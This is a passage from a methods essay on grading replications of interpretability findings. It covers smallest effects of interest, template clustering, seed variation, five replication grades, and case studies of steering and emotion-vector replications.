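A z below −1.645 means the effect is reliably smaller than S. FORRT describes this one-sided test as a form of equivalence testing and treats a significant result as refuting the claim for anyone who accepts S as the right threshold. A z above 1.645 means the effect is reliably larger than S. A z between these values doesn't settle whether the effect is smaller or larger than S.

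| Smallest effect of interest | z | Result for the replication's 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.33 | Reliably large enough |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | Undecided |
| 0.20 | −2.67 | Reliably too small |

The same data can therefore support the claim, refute it or leave it undecided, depending on S. They leave it undecided for any S between about 0.07 and 0.17. A researcher who chooses S after seeing the replication can effectively choose the verdict, so the grade for this example depends on an S fixed beforehand.

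The small-telescopes test is the same calculation with S set to d₃₃. Choosing S for its practical meaning is usually better, because the value then doesn't depend on the original sample size. But someone has to justify the choice, and interpretability rarely has an obvious value to use. A developer who wants to control a model's behavior may need an effect of 0.20 or more, while 0.05 might be enough for a researcher who only wants to show that a direction has some causal influence.

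### How 274 claims fared under different criteria

The choice of criterion also matters in real data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields including psychology, economics and education. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the project as part of a program to test automated measures of confidence in research.

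They began with a random sample of 3,900 papers and narrowed it to 1,500 eligible papers. They then matched papers with teams that had the right expertise and resources. The matching wasn't random, so the final sample leans toward studies that were feasible to repeat. Each team wrote a plan, and independent reviewers assessed it, along with an original author if one agreed to take part. The teams preregistered the approved plans, then either collected new data or found existing data that the original study had not used. The median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%.

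The main criterion was a significant effect (p < 0.05) with the same pattern as the original. By that criterion, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and weighting each paper equally gives a rate of 49.3%. Under that weighting, each claim in a paper with three claims counts for a third.

Whether to calculate the success rate by claim or by paper depends on whether claims from the same paper succeed or fail together. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one paper has five claims that all replicate, and two other papers have one claim each that fails. The success rate is 71% by claim and 33% by paper. If the five claims all depend on the same dataset, 71% is misleading, because four of the successes add little new information. Counting by paper wastes most of the data if the claims are independent.

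Effects were also smaller in the replications than in the original studies. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, and the effect shrank in 80.3% of the papers for which Tyner and colleagues could compare correlations. Some shrinkage was inevitable because they selected only positive results. But this selection excluded relatively few claims, since they estimated that about 90% of all claims in a subsample of 200 papers were significant.

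They then applied 12 other criteria. The table compares six of the 13 with the steering example.

| Criterion | Papers that passed | Steering example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate is significant | 74.8% | Pass |
| Small-telescopes test does not reject | 69.3% | Pass |
| Replication lies in the prediction interval | 51.2% | Fail |
| Replication is significant in the same direction | 49.3% | Pass |
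| Replication lies in the original's confidence interval | 38.6% | Fail |
| Original lies in the replication's confidence interval | 28.6% | Fail |

The other seven criteria gave rates between 35.5% and 59.0%. They included four Bayesian or related methods, a rule based on adding the two p-values, and the researchers' own judgment of whether the finding had replicated. That judgment correlated 0.98 with statistical significance, so it added almost no information. The rates vary partly because some criteria could be applied to only 108 of the 164 papers.

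The last of the seven, the correspondence test, avoids the main weakness of the prediction interval by allowing for an indeterminate result. It combines the difference test with an equivalence test on the gap between the two effects, using a tolerance chosen in advance. There are four possible outcomes:

- Equivalent: the gap is not significant and is reliably within the tolerance.
- Trivially different: the gap is significant but reliably within the tolerance.
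- Different: the gap is significant and may exceed the tolerance.
- Indeterminate: the gap is not significant, but the data can't show that it is within the tolerance either.

The steering example is "different" at a tolerance of 0.10 because the gap of 0.18 is significant and exceeds the tolerance. Tyner and colleagues counted the first two outcomes as successes and left out indeterminate cases.

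Tyner and colleagues do not recommend a single best criterion. They suggest that pooled estimates may be useful only where it is safe to assume that publication was not selective, and that comparisons of size suit cases where the exact magnitude matters. For interpretability, this is a good reason to report the two effects and their standard errors first, so that any reader can apply a different criterion.

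### Prompts, templates and models as units of analysis

Every formula above depends on the standard errors, which are easy to get wrong for neural networks. In a simple experiment, the standard error is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of their number. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.05 and 10,000 give 0.005. With 10,000 prompts, a difference of one extra uncertain answer per hundred is statistically significant.

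Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, note that experimental treatments rarely have exactly zero effect, though the effect may be negligible. The same is probably true of adding a vector to a model's activations, and about half of these tiny effects could be in the claimed direction by chance. Setting a smallest effect of interest keeps these tiny effects from counting as replications.

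#### Prompts from the same template

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. Researchers often write a few templates, such as "What is the capital of [country]?", and fill in the blanks to make thousands of prompts. If steering works unusually well on one prompt from a template, it will probably work well on the others, so a thousand such prompts contain less information than a thousand unrelated ones.

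The *design effect* measures how much less:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in the effect that lies between templates. The true standard error is the naive one multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

Suppose the second team used 20 templates with 50 prompts each and calculated its standard error of 0.03 as if all 1,000 prompts were independent. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The 1,000 prompts are worth about 170 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.073. With the original standard error unchanged, most of the earlier results reverse:

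| Test | Prompts treated as independent | Corrected for templates |
|---|---|---|
| Replication against zero | z = 4.0, significant | z = 1.6, not significant |
| Prediction interval | 0.13 to 0.47, excludes 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.51, includes 0.12 |
| Difference from the original | z = 2.1, significant | z = 1.7, not significant |

The replication no longer clearly shows an effect or clearly disagrees with the original. What looked like a real but smaller effect is now too imprecise to interpret, although neither effect estimate has changed. Adding more prompts per template would barely help, because even with unlimited prompts the standard error in this example could not fall below about 0.067. Getting it lower requires more templates.

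A clustered bootstrap makes the same correction without an estimate of ρ. The team draws 20 templates at random from its 20, allowing repeats, keeps all the prompts from each, and recalculates the effect. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Tyner and colleagues used this method for their success rates, resampling whole papers instead of individual claims. Several answers sampled from the same prompt need a similar correction, with the prompt as the cluster.

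#### Seeds and models

Differences between models may add more uncertainty than prompts and templates do. Two models trained the same way from different random seeds can respond differently to steering, and models from different families can differ more.

Suppose a team repeats the steering experiment on five training runs of the same model, with so many varied prompts that the error within each run is negligible. The effects are 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.17 and 0.25. The average is again 0.12, the standard deviation between runs is 0.093, and the standard error of the average is 0.093 ÷ √5, or 0.041. With only five runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 0.005 to 0.235. A single run with thousands of prompts could have given a narrow interval around 0.02 or around 0.25, which would have been precise for that network but a poor estimate of the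 effect in the others.

Replications in social science can also contradict each other. In their supplementary results, Tyner and colleagues report two tests of one claim from a 2017 psychology paper, which used different protocols. The correlations were −0.25 and 0.41, compared with 0.25 in the original study. Both tests had confidence intervals less than 0.2 wide, so sampling error within each study can't explain the contradiction. Differences in the protocols or the participants must have mattered more.

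The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. If the claim is about one released model, such as Gemma 2 2B, that model is the whole population and the uncertainty comes from the prompts. If the claim is about language models in general, each model is one data point, so a study of one model has a sample size of one. Testing a claim about a method for finding steering vectors requires fitting new vectors to fresh data, because reusing the original vector tests only that vector.

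This also affects the comparison between an original result and a replication. If both teams used the same model, variation between models doesn't contribute to the gap between their results, and the difference test needs only the errors from prompts and templates. A generalization test on another training run needs an extra term. With τ as the standard deviation between runs:

z = (d₁ − d₂) ÷ √(s₁² + s₂² + 2τ²)

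With τ = 0.093 and the original standard errors of 0.08 and 0.03, z falls from 2.1 to about 1.15. The gap between 0.30 and 0.12, which was significant for two experiments on the same network, would not be significant for two training runs. A team that has tested only one model can't estimate τ, so it can't tell whether a smaller effect on a second model is ordinary variation or a real limit of the claim.

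## Full, partial, failed and inconclusive replication

With two effects and their standard errors in hand, a grader can give each claim one of five illustrative grades:

- Full replication: the effect has the original direction, exceeds the smallest effect of interest and is compatible in size with the original.
- Weaker replication: the effect has the original direction and exceeds the smallest effect of interest, but is reliably smaller than the original.
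- Direction-only agreement: the effect reliably has the original direction but falls below the smallest effect of interest.
- Failed replication: an adequate test finds no effect of the claimed kind, or finds the opposite direction.
- Inconclusive result: the test was too imprecise, or too unlike the original, to support any other grade.

"Partial replication" is not on the list because people use the term for two different outcomes.

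### Four questions in order

The grader needs the smallest effect of interest (S) and the replication's 90% confidence interval (d₂ ± 1.645 × s₂). Comparing one end of this interval with a threshold gives the same answer as a one-sided test at the 5% level. The grader sets the sign so that the original effect is positive.

1. Was the test faithful and precise enough? A faithful test keeps the original model, settings and outcome measure, and its controls work. A precise test has an interval that does not include S. If either condition fails, the result is inconclusive.
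2. Is the direction the same? If the interval includes zero or is entirely negative, the replication failed.
3. Does the effect exceed S? If the interval lies entirely between zero and S, the result is direction-only agreement.
4. Is the effect compatible in size with the original? If the difference test shows that it is reliably smaller, the result is a weaker replication. Otherwise it is a full replication.

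The order of the questions matters for null results. The grader reaches the second question only if the interval does not include S. If that interval includes zero, it lies entirely below S, so the test has ruled out any effect large enough to support the claim. A null result that missed significance without ruling out such an effect is graded at the first question, because its interval includes S.

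In the invented results below, the original effect is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.08, and S is 0.05.

| Replication's effect | 90% interval | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 | Full replication |
| 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.17 | Weaker replication |
| 0.025 | 0.01 to 0.04 | Direction-only agreement |
| 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.03 | Failed replication |
| −0.10 | −0.15 to −0.05 | Failed replication (opposite direction) |
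| 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 | Inconclusive (direction established) |
| 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.25 | Inconclusive |

The second row is the steering example from the previous section. It would be inconclusive with S at 0.10 and direction-only agreement with S at 0.20. Correcting for shared templates widens the interval to between 0.00 and 0.24, and the result is then inconclusive at all three values of S.

The result of 0.06 is best graded "inconclusive", with a note that the effect is reliably positive. Grading it as direction-only agreement would mean that the effect is too small to matter, which can't be concluded from an interval that reaches 0.11.

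The fourth question relies on the difference test, which is too easy to pass when studies are imprecise. If the original standard error had been 0.15 instead of 0.08, the replication's effect of 0.12 would have counted as a full replication. Graders should therefore report the ratio of the replication's effect to the original's, here 40%, alongside the grade. There is no separate grade for an effect reliably larger than the original. It can be described as "full replication, larger than the original" if the claim was that the effect exists, though the original estimate was still wrong.

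A claim may be that an intervention has no effect, for instance that altering random attention heads leaves the rhyme unchanged. Such a claim replicates if the whole interval lies between −S and S, and fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

### How replication projects define success

Many projects use only two grades, success and failure. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) counted a replication as successful if its effect was in the same direction as the original and had a p-value below 0.05. Of the 28 psychology studies, 16 passed. Under that rule, the 0.025 in the table would be a success and the 0.10 a failure.

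LeBel, Cheung and colleagues developed a finer scheme while cataloguing 1,127 replications in the social sciences, and describe it in *A Brief Guide to Evaluate Replications* (2019). When the original study found an effect, a replication shows "no signal" if its 95% interval includes zero, and is "consistent" if the interval includes the original estimate.

| Outcome in LeBel and colleagues' scheme | Includes zero? | Includes the original estimate? | Closest grade here |
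|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, consistent | No | Yes | Full, if the interval is above S |
| Signal, inconsistent, smaller | No | No | Weaker or direction-only |
| Signal, inconsistent, larger | No | No | Full, with a note |
| Signal, inconsistent, opposite | No | No | Failed |
| No signal, consistent | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive |
| No signal, inconsistent | Yes | No | Failed or inconclusive |

They add the label "less precise" when the replication's interval is wider than the original's, to warn readers that the result should be interpreted only together with others. Their scheme ignores the original study's uncertainty because older papers rarely report it.

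The main difference is that LeBel and colleagues' scheme has no smallest effect of interest, S. In one of their examples, a study linked anxious attachment to a liking for warm food. The original effect was 0.60 standard deviations, and the replication found 0.03, with a 95% interval of −0.24 to 0.30. They class this as "no signal, inconsistent". Under the four questions, it would be a failure if S were 0.40 but inconclusive if S were 0.20, since the replication could not rule out an effect of 0.20.

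They also object to the word "failed" because it doesn't make clear whether the claim or the replicators failed. The objection is reasonable, and a grader can address it by writing that the claim failed an adequate test.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) combined several criteria instead. The project repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers, applied five yes-or-no criteria to each effect with numerical results, and counted an effect as replicated if it met at least three. By that standard, 39 of 97 positive effects replicated. A majority vote gives a clear answer but doesn't show which criteria an effect met. Among the 19 papers with numerical data for positive effects, 17 had replications in the original direction, eight had replications that were also significant, and only five had replications inside the original confidence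 interval. So at least 12 papers matched in direction but not in size, and a yes-or-no count doesn't show how many of those had replications that were weaker, too small to matter or merely imprecise.

The journal *eLife* published the project's reports with editors' summaries that come closer to a graded scale. According to *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability*, the summaries of the first 11 reports described four as reproducing important parts of the original paper, three as reproducing some parts but not others, two as uninterpretable, and two as failures. The editors judged whole papers, but they separated uninterpretable results from failures, as the five grades do.

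### Two meanings of "partial"

"Partial replication" can mean that a claim replicated with a smaller effect, or that only some of a paper's claims replicated. These outcomes may have little in common. For example, two hypothetical papers might each claim that a probe can read a model's uncertainty, that steering along a direction makes the model admit uncertainty more often, and that ablating that direction makes it do so less often.

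| Claim | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads uncertainty | Weaker replication | Full replication |
| Steering raises admissions | Weaker replication | Failed replication |
| Ablation lowers admissions | Weaker replication | Failed replication |

Both papers would count as "partial", but their grades differ on every claim. A developer could still use Paper A's direction to control the model, though with less effect than the paper reported. Paper B's probe works as described, but its direction is useless for control. "Weaker replication" is the right term for a single claim. For a whole paper, a count such as "one of three claims replicated" is clearer than "partial", if the grader also names the claim.

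Errington and colleagues mention a program on spinal cord injury in which only two of 12 replications clearly supported the original findings, one with a much weaker effect and the other only under restricted conditions of the injury. When a finding holds only under restricted conditions, its effect there may be as strong as originally reported. An interpretability claim might likewise hold at full strength for short prompts and not at all for long ones. The cleanest solution is to split it into two claims, one for each prompt length, and grade them separately.

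Some projects turn several results into one verdict by setting a quota, the number of results that must replicate for the study to count as a success. Chandrashekar and colleagues did this for eight of the 28 studies. Some replications also tested results outside the quota, so the overall conclusion about a study sometimes differed from the official outcome.

A strict quota makes success harder even for true claims, as FORRT's *Discussion* warns. If three claims are all true and each independent test has 80% power, all three tests will succeed only 51% of the time (0.8³). With 95% power, that rises to 86%. A paper can be graded "two of three claims replicated" by chance even when all three are true, which is another reason to mark imprecise tests as inconclusive before counting.

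### When a null result is a failure

A null result counts as a failure only if the test would probably have detected the effect if it existed. In the cancer project, 42 of the 97 positive effects replicated significantly in the original direction, seven were significant in the opposite direction and 48 were null. Errington and colleagues checked whether the nulls were mostly near misses by looking at the spread of their p-values, and found it consistent with none of the effects being real. This is evidence about the nulls as a group, but it can't establish that any particular one was a failure.

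#### A positive control that did not work

A positive control is a test with a known answer, used to check that the setup works. LeBel and colleagues recommend looking for one whenever a replication finds no effect, to rule out mundane causes such as a data-processing error. In a steering replication, the team could use the same code to apply a vector already known to change the model's behavior. If that vector also has no effect, the code may be adding it at the wrong layer or not at all, and the null result can't be used to judge the original claim. The control effect should be about as hard to detect as the effect being replicated, because a test too crude to find a modest effect would still detect a huge one.

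#### Too few trials

Suppose S is 0.10 and the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 50 independent prompts, the 90% interval extends 0.116 on either side of the estimate. Even an estimate of zero would be inconclusive, because the interval would still include 0.10. For an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.10 when the true effect is zero, the team needs about 155 independent prompts. Running that many takes little compute in most steering experiments, so interpretability researchers have little excuse for leaving a null result inconclusive because they used too few prompts.

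#### Missing settings

Replicators often don't know exactly what the original team did. *What have we learned?* (Rodgers and Collings, 2021) reports that none of the 193 experiments the cancer project selected was described in enough detail to repeat without more information. For 32% of them, the original authors were unhelpful or did not respond.

If a steering paper omits the layer and the steering strength, a null result from one guessed setting is inconclusive. A null result at every plausible layer and strength is much better evidence of failure, because it doesn't depend on guessing the right setting. But a team that tries 200 settings and reports the best will tend to find an apparent effect by chance, so it should choose the setting on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

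An abandoned test gets no grade. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes 11 papers whose cancer replications the team did not finish. For four of them, the team began experiments but stopped without any outcomes. Listing these as failures would count the team's practical difficulties against the original papers.

"Inconclusive" can also become an excuse, because defenders of a finding can always point to some difference between the two studies that might explain a null result. FORRT notes that the same suspicion applies to the original study, whose effect might have come from an unnoticed condition instead of the claimed cause. An objection of this kind should therefore change the grade only if the defender names the difference and gives a reason, preferably a testable one, to expect it to matter.

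### When the null comes from another model

Whether a null result on a second model counts against the original claim depends on how general the claim was meant to be. Trott distinguishes *idiographic* research, which describes a single case, from *nomothetic* research, which looks for general laws. Under his framework, the null result would count against a general law covering both models but not against a description of the first model alone.

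One answer is that the null result counts against the original claim. Trott argues that interpretability is mostly nomothetic, since its researchers hope to find circuits that recur across models. If a paper claims that "language models" represent uncertainty along a certain direction, any language model is a fair test. FORRT calls this the deductive view, in which a theory should hold wherever its terms apply, so a null result casts doubt on it even if the replication differed from the original. It would also be unfair to let authors take credit for a general discovery and then, after a null result, defend it as a fact about one network.

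The other answer is that the null result doesn't count against the original finding. Trott describes a model as the product of its architecture, its starting parameters and its training data. Until researchers can say which models form a common population, there may be no good reason to expect a mechanism found in one model to appear in another. Under FORRT's inductive view, too, a null result can cast doubt on a finding only if the replication was highly similar to the original study.

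A null can also result from looking for the wrong kind of match. Trott lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- Function: they do the same job.
- Position: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Development: they appear at the same point in training.
- Relation: they connect to other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

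He treats a shared function as the minimum requirement for calling two circuits the same. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so failing to find the mechanism in the head with the same number is almost meaningless. Even the layer can vary with the random seed. In the smallest Pythia model, the heads that attend to the previous token tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, so a replicator who checked only layer 3 could report a null result for a network that had such a head in layer 4.

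Replicators in brain imaging also have to decide how closely the location of an effect must match the original. According to FORRT, they may require the effect at the exact point where the original was strongest, within a sphere of 15 millimeters around it, or anywhere in the same anatomical region. For a circuit, the equivalent choices are the same head, the same layer, or anywhere in the network. A wider search is more likely to find the mechanism, but also more likely to find a chance match.

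Both answers are right, but they apply to different claims. If the test was otherwise adequate, the null result is a failed replication of the claim "language models do this" and is inconclusive about the claim "this model does this". The same distinction applied to Jacopin's tests of rhyme planning.

A null result should count more against the original finding when the two models are more alike. In Trott's data, the rise of previous-token attention during training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between different sizes. It would therefore be more surprising for a mechanism to be missing from another seed than from another size, though any two curves that start low and rise will correlate strongly. Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test their effect on the output, so his results don't show how reliably their function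 carries over between models.

### A different method on the same model

Replicators may also keep the model and change the method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for GPT-2 Small, the model used in the indirect-object work. The mechanism completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where any number above 11 is a sensible continuation. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behavior partly to neurons in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Together, these neurons lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of years after it.

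Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features to imitate those MLP layers. Its researchers selected the features that contributed most to the ten highest-scoring completions of the 1711 sentence. They varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the score of every possible end year. To do this, they multiplied the feature's activation by the match between its output vector and the vector for that end year.

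The features they highlight fit the original account only loosely:

- The feature that contributed most to the answer 18 raised years above 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It could favor 62 even after a war that began in 1790.
- One feature contributed only for starting years between 6 and 14, and another only for 11, more like entries in a lookup table than a comparison of two numbers.
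- An influential feature did the opposite of the task, favoring small numbers when the starting year was below 27.
- Another favored even end years after odd starting years. In ordinary text it responded before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons".

Goodfire concludes that transcoders recovered relevant features, many of them recognizably similar to the original neurons, but that the results were less clean overall. This fits neither meaning of "partial replication", because the researchers did not measure an effect that could be weaker than the original or retest a list of the original claims.

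Grading the claims separately is more informative. The claim that the MLP layers favor later years gets some support, since several of the most influential features do so. But Goodfire selected its features by hand and reported no comparison with random ones, so the strength of that support can't be graded. The claim that individual neurons respond to the starting year remains untested, because a transcoder feature is a different unit from a neuron. The causal claim is also untested, because Goodfire calculated each feature's contribution instead of removing the feature and observing the output. Under the four questions, the original mechanism is graded "inconclusive" at the first step because the test was too unlike the original.

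The disagreement could come from either method. Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined data from many prompts, whereas Goodfire used one prompt to select features, which favors features specific to 1711. Goodfire acknowledges this and adds that the calculation, developed for ordinary model components, may not suit transcoders. The transcoder is also an imperfect copy, with a token accuracy of 59%, so it may miss part of the mechanism.

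The two descriptions may be compatible. A hundred narrow features, one for each starting year, could add up to the same output as a few neurons that compare the years. Researchers could test this by summing the contributions of all the features for each starting year and comparing the total with that of the neurons. A causal test would ablate features selected across all starting years and check whether the preference for later years falls by more than it does after ablating equally active random features. If it did, the function would have replicated under a new method, and only how that function divides into parts would remain in dispute.

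## When the direction agrees but the effect is weaker

In the steering example, admissions of uncertainty rose by 0.30 in the original study and by 0.12 in the replication. The grade depends on the smallest effect of interest (S). If S is 0.05, the result is a weaker replication. If S is 0.10, the direction is clear but the size is unresolved. If S is 0.20, the result is direction-only agreement.

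The grades differ because S is how large an effect the claim requires. "Steering makes the model admit uncertainty more often" could be true if steering adds one admission in 20 answers. "Steering can make a model open about what it doesn't know" suggests an increase closer to one in five. Graders who disagree about S usually disagree about what the paper claimed, and more data won't settle that.

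### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

A grader can start by asking whether the effect would change the text the model writes, as Jacopin's behavioral, marginal and logit-only tiers do. If the software always picks the most probable token, raising a word's probability from 0.001% to 1% never makes the model write it, but a rise from 45% to 55% in a choice between two words changes the output every time. The uncertainty example needs no conversion because its outcome already counts answers, so 0.12 means about one more admission of uncertainty in every eight answers.

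The effects of random vectors set a minimum for S. Suppose the replicators steer with 100 random vectors of matching length, and 95 of them change the admission rate by less than 0.04. Subtracting the average random effect, as a matched control does, doesn't remove the variation between vectors. If S were below 0.04, the claim could pass on an effect that an arbitrary vector might produce, so even a modest claim needs an S of at least 0.04.

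The proposed use can justify a much higher S. If a model admits uncertainty on 40% of the questions it can't answer, and a developer needs 60% before releasing it, S is 0.20.

A fraction of the original effect, such as half, is a poor choice for S because a lucky overestimate in the original study would raise the threshold for every replication. Raw internal units are also unsuitable because their scale can differ greatly between models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports emotion steering in nine small models at similar strengths. The activation of the target emotion changed by less than 20 units for some emotions in Llama 3.2 and by more than 7,500 for one in Gemma 3. The paper attributes much of this spread to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions, rather than to how strongly each model represents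 emotion. An S of 50 units would therefore fail those Llama results and pass the Gemma one for reasons that have little to do with the claim.

When no single value of S is convincing, the grader can publish the values at which the grade changes, which are 0.07 and 0.17 in this example.

### Partial success or failure?

If S is 0.20, the result is direction-only agreement. Someone who needs a yes-or-no verdict must then decide whether a real but too small effect counts as a partial success or a failure.

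#### The case for partial success

Many interpretability claims are qualitative. If a paper claims only that a direction influences behavior, it seems unfair to fail it for the size of the influence. That is a good reason to lower S, but not to interpret the grade more generously. With S just above the random floor, 0.12 would pass as a weaker replication. Authors who also recommend the method for controlling models are making a second claim, which needs the higher threshold.

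Another argument is that selective publication inflates original estimates. If the true effect is 0.12, original estimates that reach significance average about 0.21, but only about 4% of them reach 0.30. Selection could therefore easily explain half of the drop from 0.30 to 0.12, but it could explain all of it only if the original team was unusually lucky. A large overestimate would be more likely if the team tried many layers and reported the best one. Even if selection explains the high original estimate, an effect of 0.12 is still too small for a use that needs 0.20.

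Defenders of a result can also say that smaller models show weaker effects. Work on emotion vectors offers a partial test. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector for each of 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main axis of variation among the vectors correlated with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is (r = 0.81), and the next axis correlated with ratings of arousal, or how activated a person feels (r = 0.66).

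van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated this analysis on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The valence correlations peaked at 0.76 and 0.83, so size made little difference there, although these are the best values across all the layers and are therefore somewhat flattering. Arousal was weaker, but it depended heavily on who had written the stories used to extract the vectors. With stories by Apertus, the two models reached only 0.17 and 0.21. With stories by Gemma, they reached 0.45 and 0.41. A team that used only the Apertus stories could easily have blamed the size of the models for a weakness that came largely from the stories. "Smaller models show less" is a reasonable hypothesis, but a defender has to test it, ideally on several sizes from one model family with the same materials.

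A smaller number doesn't always mean a weaker effect. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found a valence correlation of 0.72 in Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training. The 95% interval, 0.54 to 0.85, includes the original 0.81. With an S of 0.5, this would be a full replication.

#### The case for failure

The grade defined here requires the whole 90% interval to lie on the original side of zero. If the true effect were zero, a replication would pass that test only 5% of the time, although its estimate would land on the original side 50% of the time. Chance agreement, the simplest objection to direction-only agreement, is therefore a strong objection to counting matching signs but a much weaker one to this grade.

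A more serious objection is that any strong push on the activations might move the outcome the same way. Random features partly reproduced the pattern in Jacopin's rhyme tests, but *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a very specific effect in a Gemma model choosing between two tasks. The researchers added a "preference vector" to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. Across the range of strengths, the model went from choosing the steered task about 1% of the time to about 99%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The objection therefore stands until the team has run this control and shown that the effect clearly exceeds what random vectors produce.

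The last objection is that a tiny effect can't support the proposed use. This objection holds whenever the claim includes a use. A developer who needs 20 more admissions per 100 answers gains little if the replication finds only 12.

Direction-only agreement is therefore best kept as a separate grade. If the grade has to be yes or no, it should be no, because S is defined as the size below which an effect doesn't support the claim. Anyone who finds that too harsh should argue for a lower S. The grader should still note beside the grade that the direction was reliable, since a researcher looking for a mechanism to study may care more about direction than size.

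### When several claims agree

A matching sign alone is weak evidence that an effect is real. Suppose a grader starts out thinking the effect is as likely to be real as not. A well-powered replication almost always matches the original sign if the effect is real, and matches it half the time if the effect is zero, so a match raises the odds to only about 2 to 1. A statistically significant result in the original direction, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, raises them to 16 to 1.

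Agreement across independent claims makes chance a much less plausible explanation:

| Result when none of the effects is real | Probability |
|---|---|
| One sign out of one matches | 50% |
| Five out of five match | 3.1% |
| At least eight out of ten match | 5.5% |
| Ten out of ten match | 0.1% |
| Two out of two are reliably in the original direction | 0.25% |

If all ten effects went in the same direction in the replication as in the original paper, that would be good evidence that the paper was right about something. It wouldn't show that all ten effects are real, and it wouldn't change their measured sizes.

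These figures assume that the claims are independent. Vectors for "happy", "joyful" and "delighted" point in nearly the same direction, so testing all three is close to testing one vector three times. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives a rough correction. If the outcomes for 35 vectors have an average correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 34 × 0.5 = 18, so the 35 results provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

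Agreement in direction also counts as evidence of replication only if the directions could have differed. In the study of nine small models, every model responded to emotion steering in the expected direction. But the study measured activation of the target emotion, which adding that emotion's vector may raise almost automatically.

### Emotion vectors in Llama 3.1 8B

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether emotion vectors affect what a model prefers. They had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities, some pleasant and some harmful, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74). They then steered with one vector at a time on the words describing half of the activities. "Blissful"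 raised the average score of those activities by 212 points, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector closely matched that vector's earlier correlation with Elo scores (r = 0.85).

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated these experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Anthropic had not released its code, so Hong rebuilt the procedure with an AI coding agent, including a new set of 205,200 stories. Because the model is different, this is a generalization test by the definitions used here. Hong scored it on 11 checks:

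| Check | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion's own word is among the 20 tokens its vector promotes most | 20 of 171 | 57 |
| Opposite emotions push the output in opposite directions | 4 of 5 pairs | 5 |
| The right emotion ranks first for a scenario that implies it | 8 of 12 | 9 |
| Average rank of the right emotion | 3.0 or better | 1.33 |
| Activation follows a changing number, such as a drug dose, in the right direction | 17 of 24 | 19 |
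| Activation follows that number closely | 12 of 24 | 20 |
| Elo gap between the most and least preferred categories | More than 200 | 689 |
| Emotions most and least correlated with preference have the right valence | 2 of 3 at each end | 3 and 3 |
| Emotions correlated with preference, in either direction | 5 of 171 | 139 |
| Steering effects follow those correlations, ignoring the sign | More than 0.4 | 0.962 |
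| Steering moves preferences in the right direction | 25 of 35 | 3 |

Hong's blog post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, reports that 9 of 11 checks passed but also says that only the last one failed, which would mean 10 passed, as the post's table shows. The tenth pass is doubtful, however, because the correlation was −0.962, so the vectors that should have raised preferences most lowered them most. If that check counts as a failure, as it should for a claim about direction, 9 is the correct total, although Hong doesn't give this reason.

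The checks also differ in difficulty. With 64 activities, about three of the 171 emotions would reach the required correlation with preference by chance alone, so a threshold of five is very low, and the result of 139 is far above it. Two other checks failed at first and passed after Hong corrected errors in the code. One check had missed words that began with a space, and the other had used an outdated list of emotions. Both corrections look legitimate, but people are more likely to notice an error when it causes a failure than when it causes a pass.

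#### A stronger correlation with a tiny effect

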